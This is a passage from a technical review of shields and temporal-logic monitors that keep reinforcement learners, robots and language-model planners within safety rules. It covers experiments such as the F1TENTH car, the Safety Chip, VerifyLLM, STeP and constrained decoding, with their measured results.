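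The emulator is the environment, so the shield has no separate model that could leave something out. But like any fixed look-ahead, it can miss later dangers. The method also doesn't transfer directly to a robot, which can't undo a move it tries in the kitchen. The robot would need a simulator of the kitchen, which can omit the wet floor as easily as a hand-written model can.

### Learning the safe set from data

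Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the safe region from recorded transitions. They look for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume the unknown transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known features of the state and action. They estimate the weights from the data, so transitions recorded in one state also improve the estimates for similar states.

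The method starts from a safe set that the designer must supply. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the probability of staying in the set and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for actions with little relevant data. It keeps a state only if the reduced estimate is at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, a state with an estimate of 0.99 stays in the set when the margin is 0.03, which leaves 0.96, but is removed when the margin is 0.06, which leaves 0.93. The method repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The shield then permits only actions estimated to be safe enough.

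Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, at a chosen confidence level, the calculation doesn't overstate safety, but only for a set fixed in advance and with independent data for each backward step. In practice, they use the same data to search for the set and to update the shield repeatedly while the agent learns. Because the search selects a set that looks safe in those data, the set may be less safe than it looks. They therefore describe the repeated updates as a practical template, which has no guarantee unless someone certifies the resulting set separately.

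## How has shielded reinforcement learning performed on robots and in robot simulators?

The car in Alshiekh and colleagues' driving task moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees, so a designer can model its motion exactly. A physical car slips and has noisy sensors. Few experiments have tested whether a shield's model can account for slipping and sensor noise, and those experiments differ in when the shield was running.

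Engineers can combine a shield with a learner on a robot in three ways, and a good result in one doesn't imply a good result in the others. They can train the learner on the robot itself with the shield on, which tests whether the shield can handle an agent that starts out acting almost at random. They can train it under a shield in a simulator and then move the policy to the robot, which tests whether the policy still works there. Or they can add a shield to a policy that was trained without one, which tests whether the policy can still do its job when the shield keeps correcting it.

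### Ten minutes on a real car

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained an agent from scratch on an F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale model racing car. The car drove at a constant 2 metres per second, and the agent chose a steering angle ten times a second based on 20 distance readings from the car's lidar.

Evans and colleagues require the car to stay on the track, a rule we could write in temporal logic as G on_track. They find the safe states by nearly the same backward iteration as in a safety game, though they don't use temporal logic themselves. They divide the map into 2.5-centimetre squares, the car's heading into 41 angles and the steering range into 9 settings.

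The model predicts a single next state for each steering angle, so this calculation has no opponent, unlike a safety game. The model also resets the car's slip to zero before every step, so the result proves nothing about a car that slips, and evidence of safety has to come from driving on the track.

The post-posed shield replaced each unsafe steering angle with one from a conventional controller that steered towards the centre line. The agent's only reward was −1 for each intervention. An intervention also ended the learning episode, although the car kept driving. The agent therefore learned nothing from what happened after the replacement, which avoided having to decide how to credit a replaced action.

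The car trained for two laps, or about 800 steps, without crashing. This took about ten minutes, including a pause every 20 steps to update the network. After about 400 steps, the agent needed far fewer corrections.

Evans and colleagues then removed the shield and compared the agent with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator, restarting after each crash. On the physical training track, the agent trained on the car took 32.5 seconds per lap with a mean steering angle of 0.06 radians, while the simulator-trained agent took 35.5 seconds with a mean angle of 0.22 radians. They present this as evidence that training on the car bypasses the gap between simulation and reality. But the difference in lap time seems to have another cause, because the simulator-trained agent was also slower in the simulator (32.8 seconds to 31.1), where no such gap could have hurt it. The car-trained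 agent may have driven more smoothly because it was rewarded only for avoiding interventions, while the other was rewarded for progress along the track.

The simulation tests used four tracks, with three random seeds and 20 test laps per seed. On one track, agents trained with the shield completed 95% of their laps without it and crashed on the other 5%, while conventionally trained agents completed 70%.

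The crash-free training on the physical car is weak evidence about rare failures. If we treat the 800 steps as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash probability is 0.37% per step, or about one crash every 27 seconds at ten steps a second.

### From simulated arms to physical ones

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) trained two robot arms in simulation to make and serve hot dogs, then ran the policies on physical arms. A Jaco arm grilled the sausage, put it in a bun and added ketchup. A Baxter robot served the hot dog when it was ready and a customer was present.

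They wrote the recipe in a temporal logic for finite traces, along with rules such as staying inside the workspace and away from the grill. The automaton for cooking had 22 states and 43 transitions, and the one for serving had 8 states and 22 transitions. The learner was rewarded for transitions towards completing the task, and the shield's constraints came from transitions into states from which the task could no longer be completed. These constraints can change during a task. For example, if a robot must visit regions A, B and C in that order without returning to any, the shield blocks B and C at first, then A and C once the robot has visited A.

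The shield enforces the constraints with a control barrier function, which avoids dividing space into a grid. This function, h, gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. An action passes unchanged if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Otherwise the shield adds the smallest correction that makes the inequality true. Suppose h is the gripper's distance from the grill, α is 0.3 and the gripper is 10 centimetres away. At the next step it must be at least 7 centimetres away, then at least 4.9, so it has to slow down as it approaches. The shield needs a model that predicts the next state, and Li and colleagues assume that the motion is linear.

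In simulation, neither arm left its safe region during training. Learners without the barriers received a penalty and a restart after each violation, and their violations became less severe but did not stop. The barriers also raised the success rate of the final policies, each tested in 30 trials with the plates and ketchup in random positions. Li and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to an easier learning task and longer episodes. Two imitation-learning methods, with 200 demonstrations for each arm, failed at the cooking task.

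The policies then ran on the physical arms without further training. A motion-capture system tracked most of the objects, so the robots didn't have to find the grill or the plates in camera images. Li and colleagues illustrate the result with an example run of the whole task, which shows that the transfer can work but not how often it fails.

The transfer was easier because the policies only chose a path for the gripper and left the joints to the arm's own controller. The shield's guarantee therefore covers only the gripper's planned path, so the arm's elbow could still hit something the gripper avoids. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's performance depends on how closely it follows the path.

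### Deadlines during training

A robot that trains unattended also has to get back to its charger in time. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such deadlines throughout training, although so far only in simulation. In their simpler task, two charging stations move back and forth along roads, and the robot must reach one of them in every window of 90 time steps. In STL the rule is

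G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger₁ ∨ charger₂).

The robot knows where the chargers are and how fast they can move, but not where they will go. The shield therefore calculates how much spare time the robot has in the worst case. For a single charger, this is

spare time = τ − (distance + charger speed × τ) / (robot speed − disturbance),

where τ is the time left and the speeds and the disturbance are upper limits. Suppose the robot has 40 steps left and the charger is 10 metres away. The charger moves at up to 0.1 metres per step, the robot at up to 1, and disturbances can push the robot back by 0.2. The charger could be 14 metres away by the deadline, which the robot can cover in 17.5 steps, so it has 22.5 steps to spare. It can explore for now, and the shield turns it towards the charger as the spare time runs out.

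Over ten training runs, the robot met this rule in 99.56% of cases. In a harder task, it had to visit two randomly moving targets within set time windows, stay ten steps at each, and keep returning to a charger. It met that rule in 95.2% of cases. It earned less reward than an unshielded learner in both tasks because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward.

The shield allows some violations by design. When the robot's speed limit makes a constraint impossible to satisfy, the shield relaxes the constraint as little as possible, and the robot typically arrives late. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, but the bound depends on how far the shield relaxes the constraint, so it doesn't give a maximum delay in advance. A slightly late recharge may not matter, but a 4.8% failure rate would be hard to accept for a rule about turning off a stove.

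The paper's simulated robot can move in any direction without turning first. A robot that has to turn needs a more cautious estimate of its travel time, and the paper leaves a full analysis of such robots to later work.

### Correcting a policy that is already trained

*Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* used its shield only in training, whereas *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) used one only after training, on the same kind of car. The agent trained on four simulated maps similar to the physical course. On the real car, it crashed into an obstacle without the shield. With the shield, the car avoided the obstacle and reached its goal. The shield ran on the car's own six-core processor.

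This shield also works without temporal logic, using reachability analysis to compute a region containing every state the car could reach. The researchers recorded data from the physical car and set the model's noise and measurement error so that the model enclosed all the recorded behaviour. This is a practical way to meet the abstraction requirement, at least for the conditions covered by the recordings.

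Kim and colleagues report more numbers, but only for a simulated robot. Their shield enforces numerical rules derived from the robot's motion and its lidar readings. They added it to five agents: two fully trained, two partly trained, and one fully trained agent that no longer received lidar data and so couldn't detect obstacles. Each result is an average over five seeds, with 100 runs per seed. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, then the percentage with collisions, for three of the agents.

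| Shield | Fully trained | Partly trained | Without lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 3 | 85 / 4 | 22 / 78 |
| Collision rule | 87 / 0 | 85 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Collision and loop rules | 90 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 47 / 1 |
| Both rules, with replacements close to the agent's choice | 92 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 69 / 1 |

The collision rule alone prevented the crashes but hardly helped the trained agents reach their targets. The robot instead moved back and forth in front of the obstacle until time ran out. The loop rule forbids repeating an action in roughly the same position and orientation within a time window, which helps the robot get away from the obstacle. Choosing the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed made the largest difference for the agent without lidar.

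That agent still collided in about 1% of runs because the shield had incomplete information. The robot's lidar beams are about 15 degrees apart, so at 1 metre there are about 26 centimetres between neighbouring beams, and a narrow obstacle can fit in the gap. Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent these collisions. In a second simulation, where four agents had to cross paths, the shield had complete information and eliminated collisions. Without the shield, agents not trained to keep their distance collided in 35% to 49% of runs.

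They also trained agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained learning method. Even the best of 50 seeds still collided in 5% to 9% of runs.

The experiments also show why testing can't replace a realizability check. With one setting of the loop rule, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a finer division of the actions, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it still could. A designer relying on the tests alone would probably have judged that shield to be complete.

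Speed remains a problem. Kim and colleagues report that their method cannot run in real time. The shield limits how long it searches for the closest safe action, and if the search fails, it uses any safe action it can find.

### Calling the shield only where the network might be wrong

A shield uses most of its computing time to confirm actions that were already safe. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in Particle World, a simulated arena where an agent with four distance sensors moves around obstacles. A shield that checked every action changed only 5% to 11% of them, but made computing take 31 to 40 times as long.

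A policy that performs well in tests may still be unsafe without a shield. For each of two tasks, Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and selected the best five. In Particle World, these five had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a formal verifier found inputs that would make each of them act unsafely.

Verification-guided shielding uses the verifier to decide where the shield is needed:

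1. A sampling program divides the space of possible inputs into regions and estimates which are safe. It keeps splitting a region until it finds no unsafe action there or gives up and labels the region unsafe.
2. A verifier called Marabou checks each region labelled safe. It searches for any input in the region for which the network would choose a forbidden action, and if it finds one, the region becomes unsafe.
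3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. A solver can then rewrite the regions as a shorter logical formula.
5. While the agent runs, a quick test determines whether the current input is in an unsafe region. If it is, the shield checks the action. Otherwise the action goes ahead unchecked.

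The unchecked actions are safe because a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, and the verifier has covered every input in those regions. If the network is trained further, the verification no longer applies. The approach suits rules that depend only on the current input, unlike Kim and colleagues' loop rule, which needs memory.

Corsi and colleagues compared the guided shield with a full shield on five policies in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation, where a simulated robot with seven lidar beams crosses an unknown arena.

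| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the guided shield was active | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time with the full shield, relative to none | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with the guided shield, relative to none | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Guarantee where the shield is off | formal proof | probabilistic estimate |

The shield's benefit depended heavily on the policy. In Mapless Navigation, three policies needed the shield on less than 4% of steps, while the other two needed it on more than half. The run-time multiples are partly due to the small size of the networks. A larger network takes longer to run, so the same shield would add proportionally less time.

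Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped it in Mapless Navigation, the task closer to a real robot, so only sampling supports the safety of the unshielded regions there. They also left the fourth step out of the comparison because it made the test for unsafe regions slightly slower. As in Kim and colleagues' study, an obstacle between two lidar beams can cause a collision that the rules don't cover.

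### How far behind are the physical trials?

The physical trials described above date from 2019 and 2022, while the studies from 2024 and 2026 use simulators. The physical trials consist of a ten-minute training session, one course driven with and without a shield, and an example of two arms making a hot dog. Of these, only the hot-dog experiment derived its shield from a temporal-logic automaton. In simulation, Kim and colleagues ran 500 trials for each combination of agent and shield, and the bouncing-ball shield was tested in a million episodes. The physical trials show that shields can run on real hardware, but they are too small to show how often shields fail there.

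In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues described the applications of shielding to robotics and driving as first steps. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had previously used probabilistic shields for realistic self-driving cases. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer still called shielding a widely studied theoretical approach and named limited tool support as a barrier to using it. They knew of only one available tool, their own Tempest, that could synthesize shields for probabilistic environments.

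Related methods that don't supervise a learning agent have gone further outside the laboratory. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. Researchers computed the vehicles' policies from a model and a formal specification, so no untrained agent had to explore at sea. In a real-world trial, these policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones.

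*Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) combines planning with learned motions on a physical Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards and to turn through reinforcement learning, and a planner combined these motions to satisfy an STL formula. The robot had to come within 0.4 metres of a goal between 25 and 30 seconds after starting, while avoiding one obstacle for the first 10 seconds and two others throughout. It had to replan along the way because the motions learned in simulation worked differently on the real robot, but its actual path satisfied the formula. A shield has to allow for such drift in advance, whereas a planner can correct it afterwards.

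## How is a shield placed around plans written by a language model?

A reinforcement learner picks each action from a fixed list, and a shield can remove actions from that list. A language model that plans for a robot writes the robot's next step as text, such as "walk to bathroom", and another program matches the text to one of the robot's skills. A monitor can then check the step against a temporal-logic rule before the robot moves. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built such a system for household tasks.

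### Refusing a step and asking again

The Safety Chip surrounds a planner that runs on GPT-4. A person states the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. The system joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into a single automaton. The planner's prompt contains the goal and the available actions, but at first none of the rules. Each step then goes as follows:

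1. The planner writes one action.
2. The system works out how the action would change each atomic proposition, including changes along the way.
3. It advances the automaton through those changes. The action passes if every change is allowed and the automaton can still reach an accepting state, meaning a state in which the trace would satisfy all the rules if it ended there. If the planner proposes to finish, the automaton must already be in an accepting state.
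4. If the action fails, the robot doesn't carry it out. A separate call to GPT-4 receives the rules in English, the steps so far, the rejected action and the truth values before and after it, and writes an explanation of the violation.
5. The system adds the explanation to the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner tries again.

The last two steps reprompt the planner. Yang and colleagues argue that blocking an action alone would not change the planner's output probabilities, so the planner would probably propose a similar action again. The automaton alone determines whether an action is allowed, and GPT-4 only explains the result because Yang and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to make that decision.

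### Ten rules and one book

In one of their runs, Spot, a four-legged robot, was instructed to deliver the book to the bookshelf. The prompt included a worked example that does this in five actions: walk to the bedside table, find the book, grab it, walk to the bookshelf and put it there. Ten rules applied to the run, and the system rejected four of the planner's proposals.

| Refused proposal | Rule | What the planner did next |
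|---|---|---|
| Walk to the bedside table | Don't go there before going to the bookshelf | Went to the bookshelf, then to the bedside table |
| Grab the book | Turn on the coffee machine first | Went to the coffee machine and touched it, then fetched the book and shelved it |
| Finish | After shelving the book, go to the television and put the mail on the office table | Did both |
| Finish | After being in the hallway, go to the statue | Went to the statue |

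The planner then proposed to finish for a third time, and the system accepted. The delivery had taken 17 actions.

The first two refusals enforce an order, as the glove rule does. The other two enforce duties, such as G(on(book, shelf) → F at(television)). A monitor normally couldn't enforce a duty like this, because it is a liveness property, but here the planner has to announce when it has finished. The announcement (DONE in the plan, STOP in the error messages) marks the end of the trace, so the monitor can refuse it while a duty is unfulfilled. This doesn't force the planner to fulfill the duty, since a planner that walked in circles forever would never propose to finish and would never break the rule.

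The robot passed through the hallway, which the planner hadn't chosen to visit, on its way from the bookshelf to the bedside table. The system detected this because it also tracks propositions during an action, so the statue requirement was pending from the second action onwards. When the planner first tried to finish, GPT-4's explanation mentioned only the television and the mail. This omission led to an extra refusal but no violation, because the automaton was still tracking the statue requirement.

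### Results in simulation and on the robot

Yang and colleagues tested 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with one to five rules per task. In one set of experiments, the rules covered only the order and number of visits to four rooms. In the other, they also covered opening, switching on, grabbing and placing objects. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, then the percentage that broke no rule.

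| Planner | Room rules | Object rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90 / 38 | 94 / 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 / 56 | 100 / 56 |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100 / 54 | 96 / 62 |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76 / 84 | 88 / 94 |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 |

The 100% safety rate follows almost directly from the design, because the same automaton blocks actions and defines violations, and the simulator supplied the truth values. The 98% success rate is more informative, since it shows that blocking actions rarely kept the planner from completing its task. The planning was easy, however, because each prompt contained a worked example with the correct actions for the same task, and only the wording of the goal differed. The two Safety Chip rows differ because of mistranslated rules, which let some violations through and stopped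 some tasks from succeeding.

Yang and colleagues tested the Safety Chip on the Spot robot with two tasks in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They added up to ten rules and ran each task twice. The Safety Chip broke no rules and completed 98% of runs. With the rules only in its prompt, the planner also completed 98%, but only 34% of its runs were safe. Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes a program for the robot, completed 53% of runs and was safe in 55%. With fewer than five rules, the prompted planner was safe in 75% of runs and Code as Policies in 70%. With more than five, these rates fell to 0% and 40%. The study assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, so the robot experiments test planning under many rules but provide little evidence about sensing or grasping.

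In three other tests, the rules contradicted the task. Both baselines attempted the task anyway and broke the rules. The Safety Chip detected the contradiction and aborted without entering a forbidden state.

### Do newer models still need the check?

These baselines used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 planning problems about stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects and tightening nuts. Each problem had an added safety constraint, such as tightening one nut before another. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a fully correct plan for 26.5% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 for 31%.

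Most of the failures came from actions that were impossible at the point where they occurred, not from breaking the safety constraint. Such actions appeared in 73% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans and 55.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The verifier checks the safety constraint only if the whole plan can run. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's 54 executable plans broke the constraint, and none of Claude Sonnet 5's 69 did. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separately tested GPT-5.2, which took about 102 seconds per problem and solved all 96 block-stacking and object-carrying problems.

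Following a rule is harder when the model must work out when the rule applies. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) gave models software tasks with hidden LTL rules. GPT-5 broke fewer rules than smaller models in its series, but models still completed some tasks by breaking rules, especially when the prompt gave only a goal instead of a workflow. In *SENTINEL* (2025), which used VirtualHome, nearly all models planned more safely when the prompt stated the rules, and stating them in LTL helped more consistently than stating them in English. But models that could translate an ordering rule correctly didn't always follow it.

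These results suggest that current models break a single explicit rule far less often than GPT-4 did. But the problems in *SLoSa* don't include the ten-rule condition in which GPT-4 did worst, and a low violation rate doesn't guarantee that every plan will follow the rules.

### How a monitor can permit a dead end

The Safety Chip is a monitor and not a shield in the sense used so far, because nobody solves a game to build it. It predicts the effects of the next action, but beyond that it relies on the automaton, which contains the rules and nothing about the robot or the house. The two tests differ as follows:

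- **Monitor:** permit action a if some sequence of labels after a would satisfy the rule.
- **Synthesised shield:** permit action a if the robot has a strategy after a that satisfies the rule for every response the model allows.

Suppose a robot with one gripper has to put raw chicken in the fridge. Once it has picked up the chicken, it may put it down only in the fridge:

G(holding_chicken → (holding_chicken U chicken_in_fridge)).

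The chicken is on the worktop, the fridge is closed, and the robot needs an empty gripper to open it. The monitor permits the planner's proposal to pick up the chicken, because the automaton would reach an accepting state as soon as *chicken_in_fridge* became true. Once the robot is holding the chicken, however, it can't open the fridge and isn't allowed to put the chicken down. The monitor will reject every attempt to finish, and reprompting can't help because no permitted action can get the chicken into the fridge. If the rule also required the chicken to be in the fridge within ten minutes, picking it up would make a violation certain.

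A synthesised shield avoids this by including the skills' preconditions and effects in the game. Because the robot has to complete a duty, the calculation starts with the set of positions in which the robot may finish. It then repeatedly adds every position from which some skill leads into the set, whatever that skill's outcome. The position with the chicken in the gripper and the fridge closed is never added, so the shield blocks picking up the chicken until the fridge is open.

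The shield also needs a model of the people in the house. If anyone may shut the fridge at any moment and leave it shut, picking up the chicken could make a violation unavoidable, even when the door is open. The shield therefore forbids the task unless the designer assumes that nobody touches the door while the robot is carrying food. A monitor doesn't need such a model, and it works well when the robot can always recover, as it can under most rules about the order in which it visits rooms.

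Both designs also exist for software agents, which act by calling tools such as a booking system. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which uses a solver to check before each call that some continuation of the trace would still comply. They prove that every call it allows preserves this property. In customer-service tests, it raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. But like the Safety Chip, it doesn't check whether the agent can bring that continuation about. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does, by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The solution identifies which calls are unsafe and which make progress at each position, so the shield can suggest a useful call when it blocks one. They found that agents often keep repeating a blocked call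 if the guard does nothing but block. The shield also prevents the agent from declaring the task done while duties remain open, up to a limit on the number of calls. Across four domains, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 21–62% to 40–77%. However, language models translate the manual into rules and interpret some tool outputs, and their mistakes can give the game wrong inputs.

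### Reviewing the whole plan first

The Safety Chip checks a plan as the planner writes it. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) instead corrects a finished plan before the robot starts. It translates the task into LTL, then goes through the plan one action at a time. For each action, a language model receives the neighbouring steps and the propositions from the formula, and either keeps, moves or removes the action or inserts a missing step. In the paper's example of making tea, the system removes a second "pour tea" and adds the missing tea bag.

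No automaton checks the plan, so the formula is only a hint to the language model. The formula in the tea example, F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve, would also be a poor check, because a plan that serves the tea before heating the water still satisfies it.

The experiments used VirtualHome instructions and compared each corrected plan with a reference plan. With Claude as the reviewer, ordering errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan, but missing actions hardly changed, from 10.28 to 10.17. Without the LTL step, ordering errors still fell to 9.80, so the language model's review accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The ordering measure compares plans position by position, so a single missing step can make every later step count as an error. Still, a plan that lacks ten reference actions is far from ready for a robot. This kind of review may catch common-sense mistakes that nobody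 wrote a rule about, but it can't replace a check that always gives the same result for the same plan.

### Keeping the rules active during movement

A check on whole skills can miss what happens while the robot moves. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, use signal temporal logic to carry the requirements of an instruction down to the motion controller. GPT-5.4 turns the instruction and a camera image into one formula with two parts:

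(G[0,T] χ₁ ∧ … ∧ G[0,T] χₚ) ∧ (goal₁ ∧ … ∧ goalₙ).

Each χ is a requirement that must hold throughout, such as keeping away from a glass. Each goal has its own time window. The system splits the formula into subtasks, each with its own goal and all the χ requirements. The robot must therefore keep away from the glass while it opens a drawer, picks up a bowl and puts the bowl away.

Ten times a second, the controller plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement by minimising

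distance from the planned path + control effort − λ × robustness,

where robustness is the movement's STL score and λ sets its weight. This makes violations costly but not impossible, so STeP isn't a shield. A monitor also tracks the score. If a standing requirement's score falls too low or a goal's time runs out, the monitor reports which requirement failed and by how much, and GPT-5.4 makes a new plan.

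Torshizi and colleagues tested this on 49 simulated manipulation tasks with added requirements about space, order or timing. A run counted as a safe success if the robot completed the task and met every requirement.

| Method | Task completed | Requirement violated | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, a learned model that maps images and instructions to movements | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| STeP with a cost function instead of STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
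| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The gap in safe success partly reflects ability, since the other two methods usually failed to complete the task at all. The violation rates are a more direct comparison. STeP broke none of the logical requirements, such as doing things in a given order, but violated 26% of the spatial ones and 27% of the temporal ones. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that the short look-ahead causes difficulties with time limits. The controller can wait if it is early, but a deadline has little effect on it until the deadline is near, when it may be too late to catch up.

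On a physical UR3e arm, STeP succeeded safely more often than the version without STL in all four types of task. The largest gain was 45 percentage points, on fragile objects. In another experiment, the system was told to close a drawer, but a ketchup bottle inside blocked it. With up to three chances to replan, the system succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when GPT-5.4 received a log of the failed attempt and in 4 of 20 when it didn't. The log included the score over time, which showed that the drawer had stopped at the same half-open position.

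### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Reprompting leaves the planner unchanged, so a weak planner makes the same mistakes on every task and each retry takes time. Two overlapping teams, Xu et al. and Fan et al., instead use a verifier to train small language models that can run on a robot's own computer. They write the tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for skills and goals. One version, PDDL3, can also express temporal constraints such as "always" and "sometime before".

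For *SLoSa*, Xu and colleagues first find a plan for each task and then add a constraint that this plan violates but another plan satisfies. This way, the model can't succeed by ignoring the constraint. The model first learns to imitate verified plans. It then writes four plans of its own for each problem, and reinforcement learning favours those with higher rewards:

| Verifier's verdict | Reward |
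|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| Impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Safety constraint broken | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Goal not reached | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Success | 1 |

Within each range, plans that get closer to the goal receive a higher reward. *SafeGen-LLM* uses a similar scale but gives a lower reward to plans that break a constraint than to plans that include an impossible action, since an impossible action does not necessarily lead to an unsafe state.

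When Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on plans without constraints, 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke a constraint. Training on the same number of plans in which the constraint mattered cut this to 0.8%. After reinforcement learning, their three models produced fully correct plans for 70.5% to 76% of the problems, more than twice the rate of the much larger models the researchers prompted directly. This comparison favours the small models because they were trained on the same four types of task.

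In *SafeGen-LLM*, two models had final violation rates between 0% and 4%, depending on the task. The smaller model's rate on the ferry task fell from 16% after imitation learning to 4% after reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 50 problems, so a model with no observed violations could still have a true rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Training makes unsafe plans rarer but doesn't guarantee that any given plan is safe.

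Both teams therefore also combined their models with a verifier that rejects faulty plans and asks for new ones. With the verifier, Fan and colleagues' larger trained model succeeded on 97.5% of problems, with an average of 1.16 attempts. Without the training, the same model succeeded on only 25% and needed 4.13 attempts. Reprompting thus depends on a planner that is already competent.

Xu and colleagues tested the combination on a small robot arm that stacks blocks. In 30 trials, the verifier accepted 19 of the trained planner's plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or couldn't reach the top of the stack. The symbolic model doesn't cover either problem.

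## Can the rules be enforced while the model is generating the plan?

The Safety Chip rejects a step only after the planner has written it, and reprompting takes another call to the language model. Constrained decoding removes forbidden steps from the model's options while the model is writing, much as a pre-emptive shield removes actions from the list a learner can choose from.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or simply the likeliest. A constrained decoder also runs an automaton for the rule and keeps track of its state. Before each pick, it masks any token after which no continuation could satisfy the rule, setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest, as masked PPO does with forbidden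 actions:

q(x | text) ∝ p(x | text) · 1[some continuation of text + x satisfies the rule].

Here p is the model's own probability for token x, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Developers already use such masks to make models write valid JSON, a standard data format. A JSON object starts with an opening brace, so at the first step the decoder masks nearly everything else. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that masking slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 8%. But the decoder has to read and change the model's probabilities, so if a planner runs behind a company's interface that doesn't allow this, reprompting may be the only option.

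The mask accepts a token if it can lead to a valid text, however long. A model could therefore keep opening braces until it reached its length limit, without writing a forbidden token. In a test where the model had to write function calls in JSON, Dang and colleagues found that about 5% of masked outputs were still invalid. Their own decoder also counts the tokens left and masks any token after which the text couldn't be finished within the limit, and all its outputs were valid.

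### Tokens and whole actions

Household rules apply to actions, but the decoder picks one token at a time. An automaton for the glove rule can't process "open" until the decoder has picked the next word, which could be "oven" or "fridge".

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rules during generation by listing the text of every action whose preconditions currently hold. The decoder permits a token only if the text written so far, plus that token, matches the beginning of an action on the list. Suppose the list contains "open fridge", "open drawer" and "walk to sink". At the start, the decoder permits "open" and "walk". After "open", it permits "fridge" and "drawer" but not "oven". Once the action is complete, the system applies the action's effects to its record of the world and makes a new list.

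Such a mask ensures that a plan can run, provided the record is correct, but the plan may still fail to reach the goal. Albinhassan and colleagues tested this with a 27-billion-parameter model. In VirtualHome, the mask alone raised task success from 61% to 98.5%. In ALFWorld, a household simulator with longer tasks, success was 32.3% with the mask alone, 29.2% with only a tree search over possible plans, and 95.5% with both. Most of the remaining failures came from the vision stage, which might miss an object such as a fork that blended into the tabletop.

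### From a command to a masked plan

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SELP*, apply constrained decoding to temporal-logic rules. Their system takes an English command that contains both the task and its constraints, such as visiting every room in a building but the green room before the yellow one. It then works as follows:

1. It replaces the place names with letters, so that the translator doesn't depend on a particular building.
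2. A language model explains and rewords the command in 20 ways. For each rewording, a second model, trained to translate English into LTL, writes 10 formulas.
3. A program called Spot sorts the 200 formulas into groups that are logically equivalent. The system takes its formula from the largest group and puts the place names back.
4. It converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, the standard kind of automaton for LTL. Wu and colleagues use only formulas that a finite plan can satisfy, so a plan succeeds once it reaches an accepting state.
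5. The planner, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes one action. If no path in the automaton leads from the resulting state to an accepting state, the decoder masks that action and draws again.

In their example of the last step, the planner has written "Goto" and gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. Going to A would break a constraint. With A removed, B's probability rises to 0.19/0.25 = 0.76, and the planner goes to B.

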